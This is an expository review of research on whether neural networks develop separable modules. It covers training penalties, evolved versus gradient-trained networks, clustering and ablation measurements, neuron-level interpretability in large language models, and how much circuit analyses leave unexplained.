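Dropout, a common training technique, switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Switching off a neuron with activity h changes its activity by −h. If this happens with probability p, the average squared change is ph², which grows with activity in the same way as noise with α = 2. Dropout, which engineers use for other reasons, may therefore make some networks more modular, although this evidence comes from a task made of four unrelated parts.

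In another test, the task required combining two of the four inputs, either before or after the network applied its functions. With the penalty on weights times activity, the network combined them in the first layer when the task required early mixing and in the last layer when it required late mixing. It kept the channels separate everywhere else.

### The cost in data

The penalty doesn't specify which inputs matter for which output, so the network has to learn this from examples. To learn that the first output doesn't depend on the second input, it needs examples close enough together to show how the output changes in each direction. Qian and colleagues estimate that if the range of each of D inputs has to be divided into m intervals, there are m^D boxes, and each box needs a number of examples roughly proportional to D.

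If m is 4, for example, there are 256 boxes for four inputs and 65,536 for eight. Going from four inputs to eight then multiplies the number of examples needed by about 512. The number of examples needed also grew exponentially in the simulations. A learner that knew in advance that the functions were separate could learn all of them from about as many examples as it needs for one.

Qian and colleagues also built networks with separate channels from the start. In one task, the networks had to compute exp[−2(x² + y²)], but in every training example x and y had the same sign. A network with a module for each input usually gave the right answer for opposite signs too, while a fully connected network did much worse. Each module had learned to square its input, up to a constant factor and offset, so one could explain the network in a sentence.

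In about two or three runs out of 20, however, the modules learned a function closer to a square that keeps the sign of its input. This fits all the training examples but fails when the signs differ, because the two contributions then partly cancel. Each component of the network is still easy to explain separately, even though it computes the wrong function.

### A penalty on connections

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained one network to apply five rules to a pair of seven-bit numbers, a and b. The rules were a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), the last of which combines addition and multiplication. The network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and gave all five answers at once. Shi and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the weights during training.

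To find which weights a rule depended on, they estimated how much its output would change if they removed each weight in turn. In each layer, they selected the quarter of the weights that most affected each rule, excluding any with practically no effect. They then scored how strongly the selected weights' influence was concentrated on single rules.

The median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a penalty of strength 1 and 0.88 with a penalty of strength 5. Raising the strength to 10 did not increase the score further. The first layer remained much less specialised, so the rules still shared the early processing.

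A penalty on squared weights, also of strength 5, had a weaker effect. The deeper layers were less specialised, and the subnetworks selected for each rule were larger and less accurate. We would expect this from the two-by-two model, where a squared penalty favours several weak connections over one strong one.

The fixed threshold makes the scores hard to interpret. Selecting the top quarter of the weights yields a subnetwork for every rule, whether or not the network has modules. Without a penalty, each subnetwork contained about a quarter of the weights mainly because of the threshold. A different threshold might have given different scores.

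Running each subnetwork with the other weights switched off gives better evidence. Each subnetwork kept much of its accuracy on its own rule and did worse on the other rules. With a penalty of strength 5, the subnetworks were much smaller than without a penalty, yet almost as accurate on their own rules as the full network. The same procedure found task-specific subnetworks in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, though Shi and colleagues did not vary the penalty there.

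The researchers also tested whether the subnetworks could be recombined. The addition subnetwork computed a + b, and the multiplication subnetwork then multiplied the result by a. With penalties of 5 and 10, the combination was at least as accurate on the fifth rule as the full network, without further training. This is good evidence that the subnetworks have separate functions. However, the researchers converted the intermediate answer into clean bits and fed it back through the network's inputs, so the subnetworks never had to use each other's internal signals.

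Penalties can also be too strong. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes networks that learned by trial and error to move around simulated environments. As the penalty increased, separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement appeared. At still higher penalties, the networks responded only to information about the goal, and eventually their performance collapsed.

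A connection cost was enough to produce modules in the evolved retina networks, but it may not be enough in networks trained by gradient descent. Béna and Goodman point out that two studies of networks trained with connection costs needed another penalty or optimisation technique to produce modular structure. *Growing Brains* uses brain-inspired modular training, which gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections. Neurons with similar functions ended up close together and connected to one another.

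### Which variables get their own neurons

All these tasks had parts that could vary independently, but other tasks may not. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence*, worked out when it is most efficient for each neuron to represent only one variable, assuming that activity can't be negative and uses energy. They found that this requires the variables' ranges to be independent, which is a weaker condition than statistical independence. The value of one variable may make some values of another more likely, but it must not rule any out.

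To see why, suppose that x and y both lie between −1 and 1 and average zero, and that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the two plus a constant just large enough to keep it from going negative. If one neuron carries x and the other carries y, their activities are 1 + x and 1 + y. Two mixed neurons, carrying (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, need a constant of √2 each if every combination of extreme values can occur. If energy use is the average squared activity, the separate neurons use 1² + 1² = 2 plus the variances of x and y, while the mixed neurons use 2 + 2 = 4 plus the same total variance. The separate neurons use less energy even if x and y are strongly correlated.

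Now suppose that x and y are never large at the same time, so that |x| + |y| is at most 1. The lowest value of each mixture is then −1/√2, so each mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1/√2. Together, the mixed neurons use 1 (½ + ½) plus the variances, whereas the separate neurons still use 2 plus the variances. Mixing therefore uses less, even if x and y are uncorrelated.

Dorrell and colleagues confirmed their predictions by training several kinds of network. Their theory implies that a network can mix variables in its neurons because mixing is the efficient solution, in which case better training would not separate them. It also suggests that adding training examples with missing combinations of values can make a network easier to explain. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* also reports single neurons that specialise in certain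 variables, in networks whose correct response depends on the context.

### Groups that compete

Another approach is to divide the neurons into groups before training and let training determine what each group does. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) did this in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, with networks that sort photographs into 100 classes. They split a layer of 512 neurons into four groups, so that only the group with the strongest activity stays on for each photograph. An added training term, which does not depend on the class labels, encourages the network to choose one group decisively for each photograph and to use all four about equally often.

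The table compares these networks with ordinary ones and with networks trained to keep the connections between groups weak. The second row gives the mutual information between a photograph's class and its most active group. This would be 1.39 if all the photographs in a class had the same most active group and each group was the most active equally often. The last two rows come from an ablation test, in which a class belongs to the group that is most often the most active for its photographs.

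| | Ordinary | Weak connections between groups | Competing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Information about the class | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy lost on a group's own classes when it is removed (points) | 32.2 | 37.4 | 22.4 |
| Accuracy lost on other classes (points) | 21.6 | 15.5 | 11.4 |

Competition made the groups far more informative with little loss of accuracy. Similar classes, such as different breeds of dog, tended to share a group. Weak connections between the groups did almost nothing to make them specialise, which agrees with Béna and Goodman's findings when they controlled the wiring.

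The ablation test gives weaker support. Removing a group hurt its own classes more than the others, by 11.0 percentage points in the competing network and 10.6 in the ordinary one, whose groups were arbitrary. Some gap is likely in any network, because the test assigns each class to the group that is most active for it. The networks differed more in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2 points in the competing network and 6.8 in the ordinary one.

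Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the same added term but left all the groups switched on. The groups still specialised, but the network became much less accurate when only one group was switched on at a time. The groups depended on one another, so a researcher who looked only at which photographs activated each group would have overestimated their independence.

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, penalised the information shared between groups of neurons instead. Their networks were recurrent (neurons can feed back into one another), and one task was to remember two independent bits. The groups' activity separated before their connections did, so measuring the connections partway through training would have underestimated how far the functions had separated.

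In both studies, the researchers chose the module boundaries. The results show that gradient descent can give predefined modules distinct functions, but they don't show whether a network trained without predefined modules would develop any.

### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared evolved and trained networks directly in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of mutated offspring. There was no target, and users could change their minds about what they were breeding.

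A small network generates each picture by taking the coordinates of every point and returning its colour. Plotting a single hidden neuron's output at every point gives a picture of what that neuron computes. Researchers can therefore inspect the network's complete behaviour, which nobody can do for a large network.

Kumar and colleagues' main example is an evolved network that generates a picture of a skull. They rewrote it as an equivalent network with regular layers, then took the same layers with random weights and trained them by gradient descent to produce the same picture. The two pictures are practically identical, but the networks produce them in very different ways.

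In the evolved network, symmetry between left and right appears in the early layers and persists. The network has only 24 distinct hidden patterns, some of which correspond to features such as the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons show irregular patches, and the two halves become symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight of the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that have no clear meaning.

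Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing several times in separate places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite organisation is unified and factored. Only the distinction between entangled and factored concerns modularity. The evolved skull network uses the same neurons for the left and right sides and separates features such as the mouth from the rest, whereas the modular retina networks had a separate module for each side.

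Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network looked disorganised only because they had treated its neurons as the units. They tried a different set of axes for the activations, and they also changed many weights at once in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of units. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. They published the effects of changing each weight, so readers can check whether the examples are representative.

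The two networks also differed in whether they had a fixed goal, so the comparison does not show that evolution is better than gradient descent at finding modules. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular Picbreeder images, without people choosing which images to breed. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests the fixed goal matters more than the search method, as it did in the logic circuits.

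Picbreeder is also a poor model of natural selection. Its users could see the pictures and tended to like symmetry, and they may have preferred pictures that seemed likely to produce interesting offspring. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did. The networks also started small and grew gradually. Any of these could explain why the networks were well organised. The paper examines only three pictures in detail, though earlier work on Picbreeder found that well-organised networks were common there.

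### Can gradient descent find the tidy network?

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested how much of the difference was due to wiring. They kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, set the other weights to random values and retrained the network. Afterwards, many of its hidden patterns were symmetric, and its organisation partly resembled the original's. Kumar and colleagues had started from a network with the same layers but without this constraint on its connections.

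Do and colleagues also got better wiring without copying the evolved network. They trained a densely connected network, removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, and retrained it, repeating this until 343 of 5,477 weights were left. The remaining neurons had clearer and more symmetric patterns. Three standard methods that removed the same number of weights did not have this effect, so having few connections isn't enough to produce these patterns. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

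They scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. The standard methods scored 0 on all three Picbreeder pictures. The weakest version of their own method scored only 0.05 to 0.07, but better optimisation raised this. The score is an imperfect measure of organisation, because a weight that barely affects the picture also passes the test.

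Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a learned penalty without changing the network's wiring. A second network tries to compress the first network's hidden patterns and then reconstruct them, and the first network is trained to do its task while keeping those patterns easy to reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more symmetric and orderly hidden patterns.

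Sheppard and colleagues also trained small transformers to divide whole numbers modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the best version of the penalty, the median network needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve new examples as with an ordinary penalty on weights alone. The penalty can therefore speed up learning of a general solution, but that solution may not be modular, since a pattern can be regular and still involve every neuron.

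These replies weaken the idea that gradient descent can't find organised networks. But each method adds something to ordinary training, and the evidence for better organisation comes mainly from looking at the hidden patterns of small networks that draw pictures.

### Changing goals during training

There are few direct tests of modularly varying goals with gradient descent. One is the small experiment with digits by a reader of the AI Safety Camp posts, and its result was only suggestive.

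In *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks, together or one after another, than when they learned only one. Shi and colleagues add that these networks could grow new connections during learning, and that reusing the modular wiring with fresh weights helped later learning, especially in networks with little capacity. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the theory, but learning new tasks in sequence is different from repeatedly recombining the same subtasks.

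Learning several tasks together is not enough to produce clear modules. Qian and colleagues' network learned four separate functions at once and stayed mixed unless the researchers added suitable noise or a penalty. Shi and colleagues' network learned five rules at once and scored only 0.28 without a penalty. In the two-by-two model, training on all the goals together has the same effect as switching between them very quickly. If this holds for deeper networks, very fast switching would not have separated these tasks either. Slower switching might, because the network would have time to adapt to each goal. Testing this would require training identical networks on the same subtasks at several switching speeds and comparing them with a network that learned all the combinations together.

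Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, alternated between goals to study whether an already organised network stays organised. They trained a network on a changed version of one part of a picture, such as an open mouth, then trained that part back to the original. After repeating this cycle many times, they measured the damage to the parts they had not trained. The organised networks, which came from Picbreeder, were damaged much less than networks trained from scratch by gradient descent. Networks trained from scratch to imitate the hidden patterns of the organised ones were also damaged less, which suggests that the organisation itself was responsible.

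The simplest example is the function |x|, which a network can compute by adding max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). If one weight multiplies the sum, training on positive numbers alone changes the slope on both sides, and training back restores both. But a network with an independent weight for each side would also pass the test, because training on positive numbers would not change the negative side. The test therefore detects entanglement but can miss duplication.

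The organised networks resisted damage only when the changes suited their organisation and were small enough. If the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent changed other weights as well and broke the symmetry, even though changing the one shared weight would have been enough.

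## Measurements on large trained networks

Experimenters who train a network on four separate functions know which parts to look for, but nobody knows this in advance for a network that recognises a thousand kinds of object or continues any text. A researcher looking for modules in such a network has to decide what counts as a part, whether to measure connections or function, and what to compare the result with.

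The comparison matters because a search for structure nearly always finds some. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the huge number of spots tested. Méloux and colleagues warn that several popular methods for explaining neural networks, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

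### Clusters of connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured structure alone. They turned image-recognition networks into graphs, where the weight of each link is the absolute size of the connection between two neurons, or between two groups of neurons that each look for one pattern across the whole picture. An algorithm then divided each graph into 12 clusters, which they scored by

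n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X).

The sum runs over the clusters. W(X, rest) is the total weight of the links that leave cluster X, and vol(X) is the sum, over the neurons in X, of the weight of each neuron's links. Dividing n-cut by 12 therefore gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads out of it. If the clusters were equal in size and the links were unrelated to them, this share would be about 92 per cent.

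The table gives this share for six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The last column gives the average share for 100 copies of each network with the weights in each layer shuffled. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
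| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Every network was more modular than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, so chance is a poor explanation. But the differences are small, and in four of the six networks most of the connection weight leads out of the average cluster. The share leading out is lowest in Inception-V3, mainly because engineers designed it with parallel branches, which its shuffled copies also have. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its smaller trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

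Other networks gave mixed results. Small convolutional networks trained on digits were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on small photographs was much less clusterable than its shuffled copies, unless its training included both dropout and pruning, which removes the weakest connections.

It is also doubtful that the clusters correspond to subtasks. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to memorise 3,000 images of noise with random labels, a task with no meaningful parts. On average, 72.9 per cent of a cluster's connection weight led outside the cluster, against 76.3 per cent in the shuffled copies. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the figures were 74.0 and 76.5 per cent, so memorising noise produced at least as much clustering as recognising digits.

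The task did matter in another experiment. When networks had to add two digits shown side by side, their share was 6.0 percentage points lower than their shuffled copies' share. The difference was 0.9 points when both halves of the image showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. But with pictures of clothes instead of digits, the two differences were nearly the same, at 3.4 and 2.9 points.

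### Subnetworks that perform one task

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) measured function by finding which of a network's weights could perform a given subtask. They trained the network, froze its weights and gave each weight an on/off switch. They then trained only the switches to perform the subtask, with a penalty for each weight left on. To check the result, they inverted the switches and tested what the weights that had been off could do.

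Researchers tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when a function occurs twice. In one task, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to report a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. A single adder, used twice, would be enough for both sums.

The networks learned two adders. In a recurrent network, the weights selected for the first sum were 100 per cent accurate on that sum and 1 per cent accurate on the other, the same as guessing. With those weights off and the rest on, accuracy was 2 per cent on the first sum and 100 per cent on the second. The two functions were almost perfectly separate, which makes the network take longer to explain, because someone who has worked out the first adder can't assume that the second works the same way.

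Csordás and colleagues found that when a network had to add or multiply the same pair of numbers on request, it used partly different weights for the two operations. The operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in between. The researchers concluded that weight sharing depends more on whether two functions have the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions are.

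One network was trained to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves. The same rules governed all combinations of words, but some of the network's weights were necessary only for particular combinations. Breaking such a network into parts may therefore yield a long list of special cases instead of a few rules.

Csordás and colleagues took networks that sorted photographs into ten classes and trained the switches on only nine of them. Accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others hardly changed. When aeroplanes were left out, for example, the network tended to call them birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. This suggests that each class has some weights of its own. The drop may overstate this separation, because switches trained without any aeroplanes can improve the network's score by turning off whatever made it wrongly answer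 "aeroplane".

A more general weakness of learned switches is that choosing which weights to keep can create a function as well as reveal one. Researchers have found subnetworks that classify images well inside networks with random weights. The inverted test on the two adders is stronger evidence because it shows that the trained network relied on the weights that Csordás and colleagues removed.

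In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to turn large general models into small ones that keep only a particular skill. They found that skills often don't fit neatly into any set of components that can be removed whole, so deleting components often isn't enough to isolate one skill. To separate skills more cleanly, they tried further training with a regularisation term that concentrates the desired skill in the components to be kept while the model unlearns other skills.

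They also found, on an artificial task, that networks sometimes have to train on a broad range of examples to learn a narrow skill, because that skill builds on simpler ones. Deleting everything that seems to belong to other skills could therefore remove part of the skill the researcher wants to keep.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

An alternative to deleting weights is to try to write a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any given input. The right split then depends on the inputs. For example, the identity matrix that evolved in the two-goal model is the sum of one piece that passes on the first input and another that passes on the second. It is also the sum of the matrix with 1/2 in every entry and the matrix with rows (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2).

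If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first way of splitting the matrix needs only one piece for each input, and the second needs both. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. Requiring that few pieces be active can therefore favor one of two descriptions even when a penalty on squared weights is equal for both.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied a method of this kind to a small language model, which has 67 million parameters according to Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the work. The method measures function, using the original model's behaviour as the baseline. It also works on the attention layers, which move information between words and which sparse autoencoders have had trouble with.

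Braun and colleagues test the pieces by adversarial ablation, which searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they would look unimportant in a test that only removed them together, but removing only one changes the output by 5. In a summary of the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they report that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which pieces mattered. They think this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods, which would include many of the circuits in the literature.

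Early evidence suggests that the pieces are useful units. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project on the same model, retraining went better when it changed only the one piece that was exclusively about German. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that the method found fewer active pieces in the model's neuron layers than there are neurons. If the count is right, the model does not need many more parts than it has neurons. But both results come from one small model, so they are limited evidence about models thousands of times larger.

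Even with good units, connections can suggest interactions that never happen. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer. The strength of the connection from one feature to another depends on the overlap between the direction the first writes to and the direction the second reads from. Under superposition, these directions can't all be perpendicular. For instance, two directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart have an overlap of −1/2, even if no text ever activates both features.

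In earlier work on the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, Turner and colleagues found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A structural measure such as n-cut would count all of these connections, and a graph of them would look more tangled than the computation is. Turner and colleagues therefore score each connection by how much it affects the model's output and whether it helps or harms.

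### Neurons with one main job

Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job came from auditing the open language model Qwen3-32B to see whether the contexts in which a neuron is active belong together. Another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

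The difference may come from better tools and newer models, or from a looser standard for which inputs belong together. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then during training came to respond to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew by reasonable steps, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs. The audits measure what a neuron's activity means, which is different from both structural and functional modularity.

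In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used ablation to test function in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. For each token, they switched off the 92.2 per cent of expert neurons with the weakest activations. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent.

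Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. Using only the description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This was an easy test because the comparison passages were random, and even a vague description of a neuron for Colorado would separate passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, they replaced an ablated neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. They concede that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

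In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap asked what a neuron adds to the model's running total of information. They read each contribution with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool from Anthropic that identifies words the model's internal activity could lead it to say. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

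Their results for facts are less favourable to modularity. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Researchers can therefore find neurons that represent parts of a fact, but they usually can't find one small group that holds the whole fact.

The same problem affects attempts to make models forget. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Doing well on a test of forgetting is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was in a separate part of the model that training could delete.

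A neuron can have one clear function without belonging to a module. Every gate in Kashtan and Alon's tangled circuits was a NAND gate, whose function is easy to state, but the circuits were hard to explain because of how the gates were connected. In the largest Gemma 3 model that inneratom-ai tested, about 286,000 neurons must stay active for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Those neurons form about 41 billion pairs that might interact, and none of the three neuron studies set out to show that the neurons fall into separate groups.

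### Do experts match tasks?

Models divided into experts are modular by design, at least in part. In some layers, a component called a router sends each token to a few of the many experts, and the rest do no computation for that token. The design determines which neurons belong to each expert, so researchers don't have to search for the boundaries. It is still an open question whether the experts have functions that a person would recognise.

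"Mixtral of Experts" compares how the routers in Mixtral, an open model released in 2023, assigned different kinds of text to experts, including biology abstracts, philosophy papers and computer code. The routers showed no obvious specialisation by topic, but they did respond to form. For example, they often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and in the deeper layers consecutive tokens shared an expert about twice as often as expected by chance. OLMoE, a later model with more and smaller experts, showed clearer specialisation in some kinds of text, including scientific papers and code.

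These comparisons describe which tokens an expert receives. Showing that the expert does something the others could not do requires an ablation test. Judging by inputs alone can be misleading. In Rossigneux and Haroun's small image networks, groups with distinct inputs still depended on one another.

The router can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. In expert models, a neuron's strongest activations tend to fall on only a few distinct tokens, but the neuron receives only the tokens that its router sends. inneratom-ai therefore sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, and measured the neurons on those groups. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups, so much of their apparent specialisation came from sorting the tokens.

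inneratom-ai has not repeated this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. But the 92.2 per cent figure for that model leaves out a shared expert, which is active for every token. Counting it, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the rule that Tigges and colleagues used. If one ranks all the neurons together, about 12 per cent are enough for the same loss.

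### Training with few connections

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described language models that they had trained to be easier to separate into parts. They forced most weights to be exactly zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They tested the models on 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still perform it well while every other unit was held at its average activity. This is a functional test. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of ordinary dense models with a similar loss.

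The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to describe completely. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another, then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and circuit size, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Leading language models have many thousands of times as many weights.

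A small circuit also differs from a module. The test shows that a few units are enough for a task, but the same units may take part in many others. If they do, the whole model may be hard to explain even though the quotation-mark task is easy. The researchers also chose 20 simple tasks, which are weak evidence of how large the circuit for an everyday request would be.

### Parts that compensate for one another

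In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that removing parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, changed how other parts behaved, contrary to the assumption behind ablation tests. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads did most of the copying of the name Mary to the end. When the researchers ablated these heads, others that had contributed little before began to copy the name, and the model still did well.

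Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found the same behaviour in a larger model in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. They compared a part's direct effect, which is what it adds to the score of an answer by itself, with its total effect, which is how far the score falls when the part is removed. If a layer adds 3 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 1, later layers have made up the other 2.

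The model compensated for ablations even though it had been trained without dropout, which teaches a network to cope with missing neurons. Some of the compensation came from late layers that normally reduce the score of the leading answer. These layers reduced the score less when an ablation had already lowered it, so their normal operation produced an effect that looked like repair.

McGrath and colleagues also found that ablating a layer usually affected only a few later layers, which supports separability. Compensation shows only that some parts depend on one another.

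In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda tested how several families of models compensate for the loss of a single attention head, using ordinary text instead of one chosen task. Compensation was common but incomplete, and it varied widely between texts. A rescaling step just before the output restored up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

A simplified example shows how rescaling can do this. Suppose the parts of a model together contribute 6 in the direction of the right answer and 8 in a perpendicular direction. The total has length √(6² + 8²) = 10, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves a component of 0.6 toward the right answer. If one head supplied half of the 6, we would expect ablating it to leave 0.3. But ablation also reduces the total length to √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5, so after rescaling the component toward the right answer is about 0.35. Rescaling therefore restores about a sixth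 of the expected loss, although none of the other parts changed its contribution.

Removing one part at a time therefore tends to understate what parts do. Removing heads in pairs would show which ones can replace each other, but 1,000 heads form 499,500 pairs, and there are far more groups of three or more.

### What isolated circuits leave unexplained

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how much of a model's behaviour it reproduces without the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small had 26 attention heads and reproduced 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Joseph Miller and colleagues later showed that such scores depend heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the model, for example by replacing its activity with an average or with activity from a different sentence. The 13 per cent that the circuit didn't reproduce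 could therefore change with the method, and it applies to only one kind of sentence.

Results for larger models leave more unexplained. When OpenAI replaced the activations at one point in GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. In 2025, Anthropic traced circuits of features in its Claude models and found satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, though even those explanations covered only part of what the model did.

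By this standard, the neuron results of 2026 are a clear improvement. According to an influential estimate from 2020, a language model's loss is roughly inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of the computing used to train it, so a 2.9 per cent rise in loss corresponds to dividing the computing by 1.029²⁰, or about 1.8. This conversion is rough, and the comparison favours the neurons because Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest activations exactly as they were, whereas an autoencoder has to reconstruct everything from its list of features.

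Loss may also be a poor measure of how much of a model's structure is missing. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that the same change in output probably means far more missing structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a large model might lose 95 per cent of its circuits and still get the common cases roughly right. Losing the circuits that handle rare and difficult cases would hardly affect the average, although those may be the circuits most worth explaining.

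The researchers who introduced the J-lens, as quoted by Viswanath, say that it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Viswanath separated the part of a concept's activity that the lens can read from the part that it can't, and found that the unreadable part also influences a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute to two unrelated concepts at once may therefore miss contributions that the lens can't express in words.

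Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave a much lower estimate of current understanding, writing in response to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, also quotes the view of Chris Potts of Stanford University that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure is compatible with the neuron studies, because describing what each neuron responds to may leave out almost all of how the neurons work together.

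## Whether the comparison with evolution carries over to gradient training

Measurements on large networks haven't settled how far anyone will be able to take such networks apart, and people who disagree about this often appeal to evolution. The pessimistic argument from biology has two premises and a conclusion:

- Blind optimisation produces tangled systems unless something selects for separable parts.
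- Gradient training is blind optimisation.
- So trained networks will be tangled.

The optimistic argument has the same form:

- Evolution was also blind.
- Organisms are nonetheless substantially modular.
- So networks trained on a varied world may be modular too.

Both conclusions need a further assumption. Pessimists have to assume that nothing in ordinary training selects for separable parts, while optimists have to assume that whatever made organisms modular also operates in training, or that something else in training has the same effect. The dispute is therefore mostly about which of evolution's causes of modularity have a counterpart in gradient training.

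### In what sense both processes are blind

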